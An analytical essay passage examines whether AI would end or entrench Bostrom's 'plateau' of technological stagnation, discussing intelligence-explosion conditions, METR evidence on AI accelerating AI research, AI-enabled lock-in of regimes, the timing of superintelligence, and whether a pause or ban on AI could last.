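Bostrom's best reply to critics of his values is that both he and they might be wrong about what is valuable. If people are deeply uncertain about what is worth aiming for, they have reason to keep their options open and become wiser before deciding. A permanently static civilization would be confined to a quiet life on Earth, which a mature civilization could still choose. This is a good argument against making a halt irreversible, and it doesn't depend on estimates of the number of future lives. It isn't an argument against a long pause, however.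 It also doesn't show that development always preserves options, since new technology could make a bad choice irreversible too. Bostrom warns that humanity could be offered any future it wanted and choose badly.

He also appeals to the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. The project includes the search for knowledge, the arts, a more just society and the lives of people's children and grandchildren. Bostrom infers that Adams's view gives people a strong reason to avoid existential catastrophes. Extinction would end the project. A plateau would cut short some of the search for knowledge, which Adams calls potentially endless, but families, traditions and efforts at reform could continue. Adams also values continuity with the past, and a plateau might preserve more of that than a posthuman future would. Adams's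 view therefore gives people a much stronger reason to avoid extinction than to avoid a contented plateau.

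## Would AI end a plateau or make one permanent?

AI could do either. Machines that do research could keep technology advancing even if there were too few human researchers. But machines that watch, persuade and govern could also keep a static regime in power for far longer than human officials could. Fear of AI might also lead to a permanent ban on developing it, which could hold civilization below technological maturity.

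### The last invention

In 2009 Bostrom wrote that superintelligent machines might be the last invention people need to make. By definition, a superintelligence would be far better than a human brain at practically all intellectual work, including inventing. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could design a better successor, which could do the same, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion." He thought such a machine would probably exist before the end of the twentieth century.

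Bostrom points out that this feedback isn't enough by itself to cause an intelligence explosion. Researchers make the easiest improvements first, so later ones take more intelligence and more work. An explosion can happen only if intelligence grows faster than the difficulty of the next improvement. It can produce a posthuman condition only if it lasts long enough.

Jones's equation can express this condition if AI replaces the people who have ideas. In the equation, the growth rate of knowledge A is proportional to N·A^(−β), where N is the number of those people and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Suppose the effective number of researchers grows with knowledge as A^s. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(s−β). If s is greater than β, growth keeps accelerating, which is an intelligence explosion. If s equals β, growth is steady. If s is smaller, growth slows, but knowledge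 still increases without limit.

If β is 3, Jones's figure, each doubling of knowledge would have to multiply the effective research workforce more than eightfold to cause an explosion. Escaping a plateau would take much less, because knowledge levels off in Jones's model only when the researchers die out. Even a fixed number of AI researchers that never improved would let knowledge grow without limit, though progress might be very slow.

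Machines could also multiply much faster than people. Bostrom's example is uploading, in which a computer runs a detailed emulation of a scanned human brain. Copying an upload might take minutes or hours, and every copy would start with all the skills of the original. Computing hardware would be the main limit, both for uploads and for AI researchers that weren't based on brains. In a world with few people left, though, robots would also have to build the chips and keep the power stations running.

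AI wouldn't end a plateau in a society that had decided not to use it, and a civilization that stopped research before inventing AI would have to resume research to get it. So AI is more likely to prevent a plateau than to end one.

### What current AI progress shows

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update from the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of about tenfold a year. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people.

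The trend in METR's time horizons looks solid, although the horizons themselves are less certain. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, forum writer ErnestScribbler (2026) tested the effect of errors in METR's estimates of human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but at the current pace that is only about four months of progress.

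The larger uncertainty is what the tasks measure. Training models by rewarding success works well in coding and mathematics because a computer can check the answers, but it is harder to do for choosing a research direction. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

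None of this can show whether AI has a ceiling, because growth towards a limit may look exponential until the limit is close. But if AI ever matched human researchers, people could run many copies, and technology could keep advancing even if the AI never got any better. A permanent plateau caused by a shortage of researchers therefore requires that AI never reach human ability in some essential part of research. The poor results on judgment are some evidence of such a gap, but little evidence of whether it will last.

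Testing Bostrom's condition for an explosion requires different evidence, about whether AI is speeding up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarized in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), looks for this evidence at one leading AI company. METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though figures near 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. It guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. When METR includes models from all developers, the estimate is only 1.4 times. Outsiders can't fully check the conclusions, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

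Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides the feedback into steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. The METR report made Davidson much more confident that better AI supplies more labour. It is also evidence that a shortage of computing power isn't already cancelling out the benefit, since progress has sped up without faster growth in computing power. But the shortage could become a serious bottleneck later, and some better algorithms might appear only at larger scales. Davidson concludes that an explosion "could go either way," and that automating AI research would make progress two to three times faster even without one.

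Other readers of the report expect more acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Bostrom's condition leaves open whether it will. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR found no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. The public evidence makes an early plateau look less likely, but it doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion will happen.

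### How AI could preserve a static regime

AI could also remove some of the usual reasons regimes fall. Bostrom had suggested since 2002 that surveillance or mind control might protect a static regime, and he was more specific in a 2023 interview with Florence Read of the online magazine UnHerd. Governments have long been able to collect phone calls and social media posts, he said, but they needed human analysts to go through them. AI could analyse everyone's political opinions at once and write a different persuasive message for each person. If a regime added facial recognition and credit card records, it would have a good idea of what people were planning and might make itself "immune to overthrow."

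Replacing human analysts with AI would also reduce the number of insiders who could change sides. But surveillance of the public doesn't solve succession, because leaders die and their successors may want something different.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman take up this problem in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), a paper on the website of the research organization Forethought. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work. They argue that it would make it technically feasible for an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Their argument goes like this:

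1. The institution preserves its goals in detail. Later generations can reinterpret a written constitution, but a digital mind that understands what the founders meant could settle disputes about it. Error correction and widely separated copies would protect that mind from damage.
2. AI systems carry out the goals. They don't age, so they never need successors. The institution could check them for changes in their goals, compare them with stored originals and restart any that had drifted.
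3. The institution defends itself. If it had overwhelming economic and military power, it could suppress rebellions, stop rivals from emerging and rebuild from its copies after a disaster.

Keeping copies is the easiest part. Suppose an institution keeps ten copies of its records, each with an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year, and replaces any failed copies at the end of the year. The chance of losing all ten is 1 in 10^20 in any one year, and about 1 in 100 billion over a billion years. A mistake that every copy shares is much more dangerous. For example, if the AI systems misunderstand the founders' goals from the start, restoring the originals will preserve the misunderstanding. The argument also assumes that people can build AI that reliably pursues the goals they give it.

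Finnveden and colleagues mostly discuss what is feasible and say little about how likely it is. Of the hurdles to relinquishment that Bostrom identifies, their proposal helps most with making it permanent. It would also help make relinquishment worldwide, because AI could search for secret research. But the proposal doesn't explain why anyone powerful enough to build such an institution would want technology to stop advancing. A regime that wanted wealth or territory in space would lock in continued development instead. Lock-in by AI is therefore considerably more likely than a plateau maintained by AI.

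### Would the result still be a plateau?

The AI that makes a regime durable may also change life too much for the result to count as a plateau. The third step above works best if the regime has far more advanced technology than anyone who might challenge it. If the regime uses emulated human brains to preserve its goals, it has already developed uploading, which Bostrom says would almost certainly lead to a posthuman condition.

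| Permanent regime | Bostrom 2009 | Bostrom 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Human rulers use limited AI for surveillance and stop other research | Plateau, unless surveillance changes life radically | Permanent stagnation |
| AGI enforces a halt well below technological maturity | Probably posthumanity | Permanent stagnation |
| Superintelligence develops nearly everything possible, and the regime then wastes it | Posthumanity | Flawed realization |

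The regime with limited AI fits the original plateau best, but it depends on human rulers and has to survive each change of leadership. The regime with AGI could last much longer. It might not change most people's daily lives much, but permanent rule by machines is arguably as profound a change as any on the 2009 list. The regime would still be stagnant under the 2013 definition if it never let its AI develop the remaining technology.

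It also matters when the regime stops development. An AGI capable of governing the world indefinitely could probably do a lot of research quickly, and its rulers would have reasons to let it, such as better defences against asteroids or rebels. If they waited until AI had brought technology close to its limits, their society would have reached technological maturity. The outcome could then be a flawed realization, but not permanent stagnation. So AGI, the strongest mechanism for keeping a society unchanged, gives only limited support to the plateau scenario.

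### From "permafrost" to "permaban"

Bostrom has also worried that humanity might never develop superintelligence. He told Read in 2023 that this would be tragic, because he thinks all paths to "really great futures" go through it. He imagined a "permafrost" in which AI becomes so stigmatized that nobody can say anything positive about it, and something close to a permanent ban follows. He thought this was unlikely, but more likely than it had been a year earlier. He still wanted people to be slightly more concerned about AI than they were then.

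Part of his reasoning was about the order in which dangerous technologies arrive. If advanced biotechnology and nanotechnology come before superintelligence, humanity has to survive all three, whereas a superintelligence that comes first and goes well could remove the risks from the other two. Suppose each carries a 10% risk of extinction. Humanity's chance of survival is then about 73% if it faces all three risks separately, but 90% if it faces only the risk from superintelligence. Bostrom acknowledged that the real choice is more complicated, since preparing for AI takes time.

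In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, in response to writers who compare it to Russian roulette. He assumes that people have 40 years left to live on average, and that successful superintelligence would raise this to 1,400 by keeping death rates at the level of healthy 20-year-olds. On these assumptions, launching immediately increases average life expectancy if the risk of killing everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

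Bostrom's main analysis considers only people who already exist and leaves the interests of possible future generations for later work, so the 97% threshold can't be used to judge whether the gamble is good for humanity's long-term future. The threshold also depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would let people live very long lives. If it added only 20 years, the threshold would fall to 33%.

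A more realistic version allows people to wait while safety improves. Let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, p₀ the initial risk of catastrophe, and r the rate at which safety work reduces it. The best waiting time is

t* = (1/r) · ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it to an initial risk of 50%, using Bostrom's life expectancies.

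| Yearly reduction in AI risk | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

Waiting helps little when safety hardly improves, and a short wait is enough when it improves very fast. But even after the longest wait in the table, people would accept a 19% risk of extinction. Someone who also cares about future generations would usually want to wait longer, if safety kept improving and other dangers stayed low.

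Another objection to the surgery analogy is that patients accept risks for themselves, whereas developers of superintelligence would be taking a risk for everyone. Bostrom himself finds that people's interests conflict, which an average over the whole population hides. Old and sick people generally gain more from an early launch, while young and healthy people can wait longer.

Bostrom advises moving quickly to AGI and then being prepared to pause briefly before deploying it fully, because researchers can learn most about safety once they have the actual system. He warns that a poorly designed pause could become a "permaban," or that enforcing it might require a powerful control apparatus and push the world towards totalitarianism.

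Bostrom also describes how a pause could continue indefinitely without anyone planning it. People often care much more about immediate risks than distant ones, so they might postpone the launch each time the date arrived. Or the people in charge might always be young and healthy enough to prefer waiting, with each generation replaced by a younger one as it aged. He thinks competition would probably prevent this, but he is more worried about a single dominant actor or an international body with wide discretion.

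### Could a ban on AI last?

Most current proposals for slowing AI do not aim for a plateau. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superintelligence would almost certainly be fatal, want a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure for it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom says their proposed treaty has no end date, but that they seem to favour building superintelligence eventually. They suggest that a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help people build it safely.

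Proposals from within the AI industry in 2026 are much more modest. In the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Even if developers waited 90 days for each of ten successive models, the delays would total only about two and a half years.

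The more widely a pause in AI development applied, the more likely it would be to become permanent. Bostrom considers a company that uses up its lead over competitors to take extra precautions. This pause would end when the competitors caught up. A national moratorium could last longer, but work could continue abroad. A strictly enforced international prohibition has the greatest risk of becoming permanent, because no country would be left to continue development.

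That kind of enforcement would be hard to maintain. Suppose there are 200 countries, and each has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance per year of resuming development. The chance that at least one resumes within a century is about 86%. Enforcement could also get harder over time. If research halved the computing power needed for a dangerous system every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need only about 100 in ten years. To prevent this, the authorities would have to restrict chip and algorithm research as well as large AI projects.

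A global authority might enforce a ban on AGI for a long time, but if it obeyed the ban itself, it would lack the most powerful tool for making its rule permanent. It would have to rely on human officials, who could disagree, change their minds or secretly break the rules. If it kept AGI for itself, its rule would be supported by AI, and it might already have brought about a posthuman condition.

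If only AI were banned, other technologies could still end the plateau by the 2009 definition. Biotechnology, for example, could extend life expectancy beyond 500 years. By the 2013 definition, civilization would probably remain stagnant, because it would lack one of the most important possible technologies. A permanent ban on superintelligence is therefore a more plausible cause of permanent stagnation than of the plateau Bostrom first described.
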